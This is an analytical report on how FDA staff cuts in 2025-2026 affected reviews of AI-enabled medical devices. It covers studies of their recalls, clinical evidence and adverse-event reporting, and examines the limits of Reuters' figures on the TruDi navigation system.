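A year later, the insiders told Reuters that DIDSR had lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists and the Center of Excellence about a third of its staff. Both figures include people who chose to leave as well as those who were laid off. They probably also take the call-backs into account, which would explain why they are lower than some of the early reports. The insiders may have had reason to stress the damage, but early reports from several outlets also describe heavy losses among AI staff. A loss of about a third in both units is therefore credible, though the FDA has not confirmed it.

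### April 2025 and the departures that followed

On 1 April 2025, the FDA laid off about 3,500 people, including about 200 at CDRH. According to Citeline's *CDRH Staff Cuts Focus On Administrative Workers, Spare Reviewers*, the CDRH layoffs mainly affected staff in areas such as communications, meeting logistics and industry education. MedTech Dive reported that the Department of Health and Human Services had said it would not cut device reviewers, but did not clearly define who counted as one.

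Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told senators in May that the reduction in force had spared all scientific reviewers and inspectors, according to *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget; Makary offers details on staff attrition* (Mezher, 2025). That claim covers only the April layoffs, not the February firings, resignations or retirements. Makary said that more than 1,200 people had taken early retirement and that the agency was hiring scientists to replace any who had left that way.

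Losing support staff can also take time away from reviews. Sean Boyd, a former director of CDRH's Office of Regulatory Programs, told MedTech Dive that the cuts hit hardest in the offices that handled budgets, travel, staffing and training. An anonymous reviewer said that several divisions no longer had team leaders because they had all left for industry.

The Center of Excellence also lost three leaders within a year. Troy Tazbaz left for the software company Oracle in January 2025, before the firings, and Sonja Fulmer left for the Mayo Clinic that summer. Fulmer's successor, Jessica Paulsen, was leaving by December. But Badano was still leading DIDSR in late 2025, and Michelle Tarver was still leading CDRH in 2026.

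### How much smaller the device center is

The FDA as a whole lost more than 4,400 people, about 21% of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026, according to federal personnel data. In a letter requesting an audit of how the agency had paid for the cuts, Congressman Frank Pallone put the loss at 4,550, or almost 22%, by 13 April 2026 (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2026).

Figures for CDRH are harder to find. The center had 2,260 employees in 2024, but it left the total out of its 2025 annual report, and a department spokesperson did not supply one when MedTech Dive asked. MedTech Dive also reported that the center's quarterly user-fee reports had contained no staffing data since the one for September 2024. The FDA does publish the net change in staff for its two drug centers, which lost 1,093 and 224 people in fiscal 2025, according to Regulatory Focus. ProPublica estimated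 from a staff directory that CDRH had lost about 22% of its staff by August 2025.

The FDA's report to Congress on user fees includes an official number. The law requires the agency to state how many employees must record their working time and how many are exempt. At CDRH on 30 September 2025, 1,782 had to record their time and none were exempt, so this is in effect a headcount. It is 478 (21%) below the 2024 total and close enough to ProPublica's estimate that the two support each other. The comparison with 2024 is imperfect because the FDA may have counted staff differently in the two years, and the 2025 figure may include people on paid leave.

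The April layoffs account for about 200 of the missing 478. If most of the people fired in February returned, as the accounts suggest, most of the rest must have resigned or retired. Philip Desjardins, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, thought far fewer people would have left voluntarily if their jobs had felt secure.

In another table in the same report, however, the work that CDRH put into the device review program fell by less than 1%, from about 1,730 staff-years in fiscal 2024 to about 1,719 in fiscal 2025. A staff-year is 2,088 paid hours. One reason for the small drop is that fiscal 2025 began more than four months before the first firings, and people who left partway through still counted for the months they had been paid. The FDA has told drug companies that its staffing figures for drug review included people on administrative leave, and the device figures may include them too.

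For the Office of Science and Engineering Laboratories, which includes DIDSR, the figure rose from about 37 staff-years to 52. The FDA told industry in October 2025 that for most of the year staff had been "focused solely on review work", which had caused "some system strain", according to the National Center for Health Research's *5 topics to watch as MDUFA negotiations restart*. The increase probably reflects laboratory scientists spending more of their time on reviews and less on research, rather than the office growing. That would help the FDA meet its deadlines in the short term but leave less time for developing new methods for testing and monitoring AI.

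### Whether the workload doubled

Two former employees told Reuters that the workload had nearly doubled for some device reviewers. This is plausible for AI specialists. The FDA authorized 335 AI-enabled devices in 2025, up from 235 in 2024. If DIDSR went from 40 AI scientists to 25, authorizations per scientist rose from about 6 to about 13. This estimate is rough, because the division did not work on every device and its scientists had other duties.

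The claim cannot be true of reviewers in general. CDRH received 21,780 submissions of all kinds in 2025, about 5% more than in 2024. It had a fifth fewer people, so submissions per employee rose by about a third.

### The center's results in 2025

Despite the losses, CDRH kept up most of its output. In the table, the percentage and the hours are for fiscal years. The hours are averages across all devices, with or without AI.

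| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions received | 20,727 | 21,780 |
| Novel devices authorized | 120 | 124 |
| Guidance documents issued | 38 | 21 |
| 510(k) decisions made on time (goal: 95%) | 99% | 98% so far |
| Staff hours per 510(k) | 106 | 104 |
| Staff hours per De Novo request | 592 | 717 |
| Staff hours per premarket approval | 1,967 | 2,077 |

CDRH said it was "on track" to meet its main review-time targets. The 98% figure is preliminary because nearly half of the 510(k)s from fiscal 2025 were still awaiting a decision at the end of September. The center also issued 59 warning letters and 110 recall notices in 2025, more than in the previous year.

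The hours spent on reviews are the best evidence against the claim that reviews have become superficial. The average for a 510(k) fell by only two hours, and it should have fallen much more if overloaded reviewers had been rushing. The more demanding De Novo and premarket approval reviews took longer than before. But the average covers thousands of products, most of them without AI, and doesn't account for whether the reviewers understood machine learning.

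Some of the other results have little to do with AI. The count of novel devices excludes almost all 510(k) clearances, and therefore most AI-enabled devices. The number of recall notices would probably have risen even without more staff effort, because in 2025 the center extended its early alerts about potentially serious recalls to all types of device. The fall in guidance documents matters more for AI, because companies learn from guidance what evidence the FDA expects. But the administration was also trying to reduce regulation, so staff losses may not be the main cause of the fall.

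The staff losses also threaten oversight of devices already on sale, because CDRH's reviewers help to classify recalls and track adverse events. The FDA was already short of staff for recall work. From 2020 to 2024, it did not meet its three-month goal for closing recalls, which officials blamed on a lack of resources, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The FDA tried to hire dedicated recall staff in late 2024, but the hiring freeze stopped it. In early 2025, officials told the GAO that the agency considered its workforce plans obsolete, and it had not reassessed the staff and skills it needed, according to *GAO Probe Finds Understaffed FDA Putting Some Medical Device Recall Work*, a news article reposted by Word & Brown.

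Inspections are the FDA's chance to read a company's letters to file. Rhonda Mecl, a former deputy director of the device inspectorate, said that the number of medical product inspections held steady in 2025, though fewer were abroad. Mecl thought investigators were working longer hours to keep up and warned that "we may be burning them out".

### Why deadlines do not measure depth

The FDA aims to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 days, counting only the days a submission is under review at the agency. If reviewers find something missing, they can send the company a deficiency letter and put the submission on hold, which stops the clock until the company replies.

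Suppose the liver software does well overall, but the company tested it on only 12 patients with severe scarring. A specialist might write to ask for results on 60 more such patients, or for a warning in the instructions. A reviewer with less time or knowledge might write only that the performance data are inadequate. A reviewer who missed the gap would finish sooner than either of them. Both letters stop the review clock and both reviews can finish on time, but the company that gets the vague letter has to guess what to send.

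People who deal with the FDA described such problems to MedTech Dive in 2026. Desjardins said clients were getting less detailed deficiency letters for 510(k)s and lacked the information to respond properly. Brooke said the agency gave one client feedback on how to analyze an AI program's performance, then changed its expectations about performance targets a year later. Son Nguyen, a lawyer at Cooley and a former FDA employee, said new staff had taken over some reviews midway and were more cautious than their predecessors.

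These accounts come from a handful of advisers whose clients want quick clearances, and a more cautious reviewer may be protecting patients. Changing a performance target can also be right if the first one was too low. Still, the accounts are evidence that reviews became less consistent, as one would expect when experienced people leave in the middle of them. The FDA has in effect accepted that the letters need work. In a draft of the next user-fee agreement, published in July 2026, it promised to train staff in writing them by September 2028, according to MedTech Dive.

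Whitaker had predicted in February 2025 that non-experts reassigned to AI devices would be slower and might make "inappropriately conservative decisions", as Fierce Biotech's *Trump administration layoffs hit FDA's device center* reported. A former reviewer described the opposite risk to Reuters, saying that without enough resources "things are more likely to be missed". Both can happen, because a reviewer who is unsure of a technology may ask for unnecessary tests of one part and overlook a flaw in another. Neither Reuters nor MedTech Dive identified a device that the FDA had wrongly cleared because of the cuts.

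Reviews also appear to have slowed. The average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, longer than in 2025, according to a report by the financial firm BTIG that MedTech Dive cited. That figure includes time companies spent answering the FDA's questions, so it can rise while the FDA still meets its 90-day goal. The FDA had already missed its target for total 510(k) time for fiscal 2024 submissions, so slower reviews alone are not good evidence of the cuts' effect.

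### Replacing the people who left

Andrew Nixon, the health department's spokesperson, told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to devices with AI as to any other product. He said the agency continues to recruit and develop people with expertise in digital health and AI. His reply, as Reuters reported it, did not include the number of AI staff lost or hired.

In spring 2026, Nixon told MedTech Dive that the FDA was hiring "more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators". On 25 March, the government's jobs website listed 13 openings at the agency. STAT's "What was lost at the FDA" reported that the FDA had hired only 350 of a planned 3,200 reviewers and investigators by 7 May. Pallone cited the article in July without giving a newer figure. These numbers cover everything the agency regulates, including food and drugs, so the share for devices is unknown. It should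 become clearer if Congress adopts the draft user-fee agreement, which would have CDRH publish its staff numbers by office twice a year. The draft contains no specific hiring goals.

New staff will not restore the lost capacity quickly. Boyd said it takes two to three years to train a reviewer, so someone hired in May 2026 would be fully trained between May 2028 and May 2029. Many of the people the FDA hired from 2022 onward had just finished their training, or were close to finishing, when the firings began.

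### The FDA's own AI tools

The administration hoped that AI would make up for some of the lost staff. For fiscal 2026, it proposed a smaller FDA budget and expected AI tools to make the agency more efficient. The main tool is Elsa, a generative AI system that the FDA introduced in June 2025. CDRH says Elsa helps staff "streamline routine tasks".

The review hours in the user-fee report are only a weak test of whether this has worked, because Elsa was available for only the last four months of the fiscal year covered. Hours fell by 2% for 510(k)s and rose for De Novo requests and premarket approvals. CDRH's annual report gives no estimate of time saved. At a meeting on the next user-fee agreement, stakeholders asked how the agency uses AI in its reviews and whether it has the resources to evaluate complex AI, such as psychotherapy chatbots, according to minutes published by the FDA.

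## 2024 to 2026: studies of recalls, testing and monitoring after sale

If a reviewer misses a flaw in an AI-enabled device, the FDA has to find it after hospitals start using the device. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams used public records to study these devices after sale. They found that recalls were uncommon but often came early, and that very few devices had trials measuring patients' health. Adverse event reports contained little about the ways AI tends to fail.

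### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

In August 2025, JAMA Health Forum published a research letter by Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024, the team searched the FDA's recall database for each of the 950 devices then on the agency's AI list. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), for a total of 182 recalls. The team counted each pairing of a device and a recall number as one recall. One fault can produce several recall numbers, so there were probably fewer than 182 separate faults.

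The team sorted the recalls by the cause the manufacturer gave. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls, covering about 935,000 units. Another 44 involved a delay or loss of function, 14 a physical hazard and 13 a biochemical hazard.

These categories do not show how often the AI was at fault, because a wrong measurement can come from a bad sensor as well as a bad algorithm. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, listed the reasons for recalls device by device. They found 113 recalls across 40 of 691 devices and attributed 85 of the recalls to software. Some of the software faults were serious, such as flipped images that could lead to a misdiagnosis or a program that could bring up another patient's scan, but these are ordinary programming errors. Other recalls involved a probe handle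 that might crack, low battery life, and grease that left marks on images of the head. Very few entries, such as one for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis, look like the error of a trained model.

### What "about twice" compares

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls (43.4%) began within 12 months of the device's clearance, which they described as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Both rates are the share of recalls that came early, so the comparison does not mean that companies recall AI-enabled devices twice as often. The team estimated that 3.4% of AI-enabled devices have a recall in their first year.

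For the general rate, the team cited *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021), which covered devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017. Dubin and colleagues counted recalls of a device on the same date as one recall, while the 2025 study counted each recall number, so a single early fault could add several early recalls to the 2025 study's total.

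The AI-enabled devices were also newer. The FDA's list had about 475 entries at the end of 2021 and 950 by August 2024, so about half of the devices had been on sale for less than three years. A shorter time on sale by itself raises the share of recalls that come early. If a company recalls a device once a year for ten years, the first year accounts for 50% of the recalls counted after two years, but only 10% of those counted after ten.

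However, the risk of a first recall does seem to fall as devices age, so the shorter follow-up of newer devices does not fully explain the early clustering. Lee and colleagues allowed for that difference in follow-up when they estimated the share of devices that would still have had no recall after one year (96.6%), three years (93.5%) and five years (91.8%). By these estimates, about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in year one, about 1.6% a year in the next two years, and about 0.9% a year in the two after that. Researchers would need the same figures for similar devices without AI to tell whether AI-enabled devices are unusual in this.

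An early recall suggests that the company's testing and the FDA's review both missed a fault, or that the company introduced the fault soon after the review. It does not show that the AI failed, that anyone was harmed or that a clinical trial would have found the problem. RAPS (2023) quoted a commentator on recall research who said that companies "correct their products all the time" and that concern should focus on Class I recalls. The 2025 study did not separate recalls by class. An early recall can also be a good sign, because a company that monitors a new product closely will find its faults sooner.

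At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

### How often companies recall these devices

Lin and colleagues concluded that AI-enabled devices have fewer recalls than other 510(k) devices. The table supports this, though the groups are not closely matched. The table includes *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of 903 devices.

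| Study | Devices | Counted recalls up to | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 with AI | November 2024 | 60 (6.3%) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 with AI | August 2024 | 43 (4.8%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 with AI | November 2024 | 40 (5.8%) |
| Dubin and colleagues | 28,246 of all kinds, through 510(k) | December 2019 | 3,012 (10.7%) |

Every device in the bottom row had at least two years in which it could be recalled, and some had twelve. Many of the AI-enabled devices had much less time. About three-quarters of the AI-enabled devices are also software only, with no parts to crack or overheat. A low recall rate could also mean that faults go unnoticed.

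The studies of AI-enabled devices all started from the FDA's list, which omits TruDi, so they very probably missed the 2023 recall of TruDi's software.

### Whether better testing prevents recalls

Lee and colleagues used the FDA's public summaries to check whether each device had any clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or their stored data. Devices without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from private companies (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and almost 99% of the units recalled. The researchers suggested that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly.

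Hardware may explain much of both results. Large public companies make scanners, which have many parts that can fail. AI may be a minor feature of a scanner, so its FDA summary may report only bench tests. In the sample of 903 devices, companies had recalled 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. The 2025 study adjusted for the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether a device included hardware.

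Ren and colleagues did adjust for it. In their raw figures, 7.8% of devices without a clinical study had a recall, three times the 2.6% for devices with one. After adjustment, a typical scanner-like device with no reported problems had an estimated 4.9% risk of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one, so the risk was about a third higher without a study. For devices whose summaries did not make clear whether there had been a study, the rate of recall was 1.39 times as high, but the 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52 is compatible with no difference. The researchers still counted this as evidence of higher risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

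Their adjustment for problems that users and makers reported after sale may also hide part of a real effect. If poor testing leads to those problems and the problems lead to recalls, the adjustment makes testing look less important than it is. Overall, the evidence suggests that untested devices have somewhat more recalls, but it doesn't show that the lack of testing causes most of them.

Clinical trials alone do not prevent recalls either, because some faults appear only in use, even after good testing. Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence, had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices, presumably because they are riskier. A 2026 study in JAMA found that more than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade had serious recalls, and that no feature of the evidence before approval consistently predicted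 which ones (Craven, 2026, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical*).

The remedies Lee and colleagues proposed were trials before clearance or clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would have the advantage of producing evidence from ordinary use, where drift and hardware faults appear.

### How many devices have trials behind them

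The claim that only 3 of 1,357 AI-enabled devices had been tested on patient outcomes comes from a review that Rawan Abulibdeh, Lunde and four colleagues published in PLOS Digital Health in August 2026. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Of these, 12 had results posted in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the others had been tested for diagnostic accuracy.

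The researchers found the trials mainly through FDA records. A program collected trial registration numbers from each device's summary page, and reviewers checked the results by hand. The team then searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles that cited those numbers. A separate automated search combined the names of devices and makers with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

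This method will miss some trials. A company may not have registered its study or may have left the registration number out of its summary, and some summaries were not available in full. A summary written before clearance could not include a trial that started afterward, although the PubMed search might find the trial once its results were published. The review also counted each FDA authorization as a separate device, so a trial of one version of a product would not necessarily count for the next.

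Another study indicates how much the method missed. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's information on 903 devices, the same sample that Ren's team later used. They found clinical performance studies for 505 devices, of which 193 had retrospective studies, 41 had prospective studies without randomization and 12 had randomized trials. For the other 259, the summaries did not state the design. At least 53 devices therefore had prospective studies, compared with 34 in the 2026 review, which used a larger sample. According to the review's breakdown, four of those 34 had retrospective studies.

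The 2.5% figure therefore underestimates the share of devices that have had prospective testing. The finding on patient outcomes is more secure, because Lin and colleagues used a different method, reading the FDA's decision summaries, and also found only three devices with patient outcomes, out of 691. Neither study included devices without AI, so they do not show whether AI-enabled devices have less evidence than others that went through 510(k).

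Limited evidence before sale also makes monitoring harder afterwards, because a hospital needs a published figure for comparison to tell whether a program has become less accurate. Windecker and colleagues found a figure for sensitivity, the share of real cases that a program detects, for only 183 of the 505 devices with clinical studies.

### What adverse event reports contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of MAUDE reports on AI-enabled devices. It linked 823 devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a bioMérieux system that identifies microbes, with 319, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, with 275. These were not necessarily the worst products, since their makers may have been more careful about reporting.

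Of the 943 reports, 857 (91%) concerned malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths. Both deaths involved people who had used the glucose monitor, but neither report gave any sign that the monitor had contributed. Many of the malfunctions were user errors, such as using an expired test-strip cartridge. In one case, HeartFlow's analysis of a patient's heart gave a false negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The company classed the event as an injury and blamed an analyst's mistake, not the software. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked that explanation.

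The reports often lacked basic facts, and more often than reports on devices in general:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

These gaps matter for AI because its accuracy can vary across hospitals and patient groups. If every report leaves out the location, nobody can tell from the reports that a program is failing at one hospital.

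The categories of death, injury and malfunction are also too broad to single out AI, and the international system of problem codes that Ren and colleagues used has one top-level code for software of every kind. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports that researchers had to screen entries by hand because the databases had no codes specific to AI, and that automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace them. Reuters faced the same limits when it counted reports on AI-enabled devices.

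MAUDE also misses many faults that companies later correct. Lin and colleagues found no adverse event reports for 26 of the 40 devices with recalls. Ren and colleagues searched both MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either for 22 of 43 recalled devices. Another 7 appeared in the European notices but not in MAUDE. Some reports may exist under names the researchers did not match. Even so, about two-thirds of the recalled devices in each study had no matching report in MAUDE, which suggests that companies often learn of faults in other ways.

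### A fall in accuracy that nobody reports

This invented case shows how a serious problem can stay out of the system. A hospital uses a program that checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's list. In tests before clearance, the program flagged 92% of scans with bleeding. The hospital sees 400 patients with bleeding a year, so it can expect the program to miss about 32.

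In March, the hospital updates its CT scanners, and the images become smoother. Small bleeds now look fainter than in the scans the program was trained on, and the program flags only 84% of them. It now misses 64 patients a year, or about five a month, up from just under three.

This is performance drift, in which a program's accuracy changes after it goes into use even though the program itself does not. Babic and colleagues distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the program receives different data, such as smoother images or data from older patients. In concept drift, the relationship between the data and the disease changes. For example, a program that predicts which patients will need intensive care could become less accurate if a new treatment made a once dangerous set of symptoms easy to manage.

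A radiologist still reads every scan, so the hospital finds the bleeds that the device misses, but a patient might wait 50 minutes instead of 10. If the patient dies, the doctors will naturally blame the bleeding. Over a year, the delays have probably harmed someone, but nobody could identify the patients affected.

The reporting rules do not require anyone to look for a problem. The hospital has no reason to suspect the program, and the manufacturer doesn't see the radiologists' findings and has received no complaints. If a radiologist did complain about a missed bleed in one patient, the company could answer that the program had always missed 8% of bleeds.

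Babic and colleagues make the same point about programs that give probabilities. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be working properly. But if it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are too high. This error is visible only across a group of patients, while an adverse event report describes a single event. Reports of single events also can't show that a program works well overall but badly for one sex or ethnic group.

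The hospital could discover the drop through a simple comparison of the program's flags with the radiologists' final reports, but someone would have to be responsible for doing it. One month of data would not be enough, because a program that still caught 92% of bleeds would miss five or more in about one month out of eight. After three months, the hospital would have about 100 patients with bleeding and 16 misses where it expected 8. Chance alone would produce 16 or more misses less than 1% of the time.

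Even if a radiologist notices a problem and files a voluntary report, the form has a "malfunction" category but no field for a fall in accuracy or a mismatch between the training data and the hospital's scans. An investigator would also need to know which software had read each scan. According to FDA officials cited in the GAO's *Medical Devices* (2024), health records and billing claims often lack the codes that identify a patient's device. The investigator would need the software version as well as the product name, because a maker can replace one version with another at any time. The 2023 recall of TruDi, for instance, applied to a single version of its software.

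It is more likely that nobody files anything. The program then has no reports in MAUDE, just like a program that works perfectly.

### Active surveillance and the FDA's legal powers

The FDA has recognized that its surveillance mechanisms are "inadequate", with late, incomplete and missing reports of adverse events, according to a 2024 GAO report cited in STAT News' *A Provocative Proposal Asks the FDA to Let Some AI Devices on* (2026). Gary Weissman, who studies the regulation of clinical AI at the University of Pennsylvania, told STAT that monitoring of AI after sale was "woefully insufficient", both at the FDA and in health systems.

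In active surveillance, the FDA searches health records, billing claims and other data for signs of trouble instead of waiting for reports. In 2012, Congress told the FDA to set up such a system for devices. The agency established a coordinating center in 2016 and finished the data infrastructure in 2021. As of July 2024, it planned to start with two devices by the end of that year and expand over five years, according to the GAO.

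Funding was one obstacle. The FDA put the cost at $8 million a year and planned to cover $5 million from its regular budget. It asked Congress for the other $3 million for fiscal 2024 but did not get it, and drew on user fees instead, FedScoop reported. It did not repeat the request for 2025.

Even a complete system might not catch the failing program in the example. Health records show which patients had bleeding and how they fared, but the FDA would also need to know whose scans the program read and which it flagged. A hospital's record of a hip implant is simpler, because the patient has one device and keeps it for years.

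The GAO has also looked at whether the FDA has enough legal power over AI. The FDA told the GAO that it needed wider authority to regulate AI-enabled devices adequately, according to a law firm's summary, Akin's *Government Accountability Office (GAO) Reports FDA Expertise is Needed to Develop AI* (2024). In January 2024, the GAO recommended that the FDA identify and document the legal changes it wanted and communicate them to Congress. The FDA has since told Congress that it needs more authority, but in July 2026 it was still evaluating which powers it might need, according to the GAO.

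AdvaMed, by contrast, considers the FDA's existing powers sufficient for AI. This argument is more convincing for review before sale than for oversight afterwards, when the agency has less leverage. For example, the GAO has recommended that the FDA assess whether it needs the power to make manufacturers follow its advice on carrying out recalls, according to 24x7.

### The FDA's request for comment and the replies

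In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in ordinary use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that companies test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It listed causes of drift, including changes in clinical practice, patients, data and hospital infrastructure.

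In a request for comments, the FDA asked which measures of safety and accuracy people used, where they got their data and how large a decline in performance should trigger a closer look. It also asked how doctors' habits affect a device's performance over time and what stood in the way of monitoring. It was most interested in methods that hospitals already used on a large scale. The request covered generative AI but proposed no rules, and the FDA said it was for discussion only. Comments were due by 1 December 2025.

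The American Hospital Association replied on the last day with its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which asked the FDA to add new fields to adverse event reports. One would cover algorithmic stability, which means giving similar results for similar patients. Another would record when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data.

The association also wanted monitoring to depend on a device's risk. Makers of lower-risk devices might only have to retest them periodically, while makers of higher-risk ones would have to monitor them continuously. The association argued that vendors should be responsible for monitoring because hospitals often cannot see how a program reaches its results, and many rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI at all. Hospitals have a financial interest in this arrangement, since it leaves most of the cost with the companies.

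Device makers opposed a separate system for AI. AdvaMed argued that the FDA should use "the robust quality management systems" and regulations already in place, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed out that the FDA's quality rules already require every maker to monitor feedback, handle complaints, deal with faulty products and make improvements. The medical technology company Olympus added that manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

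These duties are broad, as the industry says. Unlike adverse event reporting, they do not depend on an injury, and FDA inspectors can check whether a company meets them. The FDA could probably use them to demand regular accuracy checks without a new law. But the duties work less well in practice. According to RAPS, complaint handling and feedback are among the problems inspectors note most often under the new version of the quality rules, which took effect in 2026.

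The existing duties would probably fail in the example of the bleeding detector. The company would have no complaints to handle. Its logs would show which scans the program had flagged, and perhaps that it was flagging fewer than before, but not which patients had bleeding. That information is in the radiologists' reports, which belong to the hospital.

The hospital association's new reporting fields would not solve this either, because they help only after someone has noticed the problem and decided to report it. Its proposal for risk-based monitoring would do more, but for it to work, the FDA would have to decide who compares the program's results with the diagnoses, how often, and how the hospital shares the data. As a partial answer, Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to the training data, the conditions of use and the device's performance.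 That would give someone a regular reason to check, although manufacturers can report only the changes they know about.

The FDA promised to consider all comments that arrived on time, but did not commit itself to issuing guidance or rules.

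## February 2026: what Reuters reported and what its figures can show

Most of the figures on harm in the Reuters investigation come from adverse event reports, so they have the weaknesses researchers had found in those reports. According to the text in Tuoi Tre News, the reporters also read court filings, looked up a surgeon in a federal database of company payments to doctors, and interviewed doctors, nurses, scientists and regulators. Five current and former FDA scientists who had reviewed AI devices described the staff losses in the agency's AI units. The claims about injured patients are based on adverse event reports and two lawsuits.

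### Reports on TruDi before and after the AI features

Before Acclarent added AI to TruDi, the FDA had received eight reports about the system, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull by mistake. Two others had strokes after damage to a major artery.

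| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate length of period | 3 years | 4.2 years |
| Reports | 8 | at least 100 |
| Reports per year | 2.7 | 24 |
| People reported injured | 1 | at least 10 |

The yearly number of reports therefore rose about ninefold. Reuters rounded the earlier period to "three years". If we count from the first operations with TruDi, in April 2018, that period is almost six months longer and the rise is a little over tenfold.

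The rise from 8 reports to 100 is too large to be due to chance. The injury figures are much weaker evidence, because there was only one injury report in the earlier period. If the yearly rate of injuries had stayed the same, a split at least as uneven as 1 and 10 would occur about 2% of the time. If surgeons used TruDi five times as often in the later period, roughly that split would be expected even if the risk hadn't changed.

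### Why more reports need not mean more risk

The number of reports in a year is the product of four quantities: the number of operations surgeons perform with TruDi, the rate of problems per operation, the share of those problems that someone reports, and the number of reports per reported problem. Only the rate of problems per operation measures risk. Reuters published no figures for any of the four, and MAUDE does not record the number of operations.

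Very different combinations produce the same ninefold rise. The multipliers in this table are invented.

| Operations per year | Share of problems reported | Reports per problem | Problems per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | unchanged |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | unchanged | 2 times |
| unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 9 times |

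TruDi's risk is unchanged in the first two rows, doubles in the third, and rises ninefold in the last.

Growth in use very probably explains part of the rise. No hospital had a TruDi system in early 2018. If hospitals then installed them at a steady pace, the average number in use would have been about three times as high after September 2021 as before, and reports per system would have risen about threefold instead of tenfold. Actual growth may have been faster or slower. The FDA's January 2020 clearance also allowed surgeons to use TruDi in more kinds of operation. The COVID-19 pandemic led hospitals to postpone much of their non-urgent surgery that year, which would have reduced the number of reports before September 2021.

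The only public figure on the number of systems comes from the 2023 recall, which covered 141. If each guided one operation a week, surgeons would have used them in about 7,300 operations a year, or roughly 300 for every report. The estimate is rough because one operation a week is a guess and the recall may not have covered every system.

A manufacturer, a hospital and a patient can each report the same event, so both the earlier and later counts may include duplicates. Duplicates would exaggerate the increase only if they became more common after 2021. That could have happened if serious injuries, which involve more people and sometimes lawyers, made up a larger share of the later reports.

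Greater alertness may also have led to more reports. In September 2023 the company wrote to customers about a fault in TruDi's software, and a surgeon who had read the letter would be more likely to report an odd reading. The first legal action over TruDi's AI had begun a month earlier. Integra bought the product in 2024, and a new owner may apply a different standard when deciding which complaints to pass on to the FDA. However, none of this could explain reports from before mid-2023, and Reuters did not publish yearly counts.

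The risk may also have risen for reasons unrelated to AI. Some of the 100 reports may describe the misplaced curette tip that led to the 2023 recall. RecallCheck, a website that republishes recall records, lists March 2019 recalls of three TruDi suction instruments, more than two years before TruDi had AI features.

Better data could separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What the data would show |
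|---|---|
| Growth in use | Reports per operation stay about the same |
| Duplicates | The rise shrinks once someone merges reports on the same patient |
| Greater alertness | Most of the rise consists of minor malfunctions and follows a recall letter or lawsuit |
| A tracking fault | Reports cluster around one software version or instrument, whether or not the hospital used the AI features |
| AI errors | Reports per operation rise at each hospital after it starts using the AI features, and saved scans show wrong labels or paths |

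The comparison in the last row would be the most informative. Hospitals presumably installed the AI features at different times, while a recall letter or a news story reaches them all at once. If reports rose at each hospital soon after it installed the features, alertness would be a poor explanation for the rise. Integra could probably supply much of the data, because its sales of TruDi instruments would give a rough count of operations and its service records should show which hospitals had which software. The company has not published the sales figures or the records.

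### Navigation errors without AI

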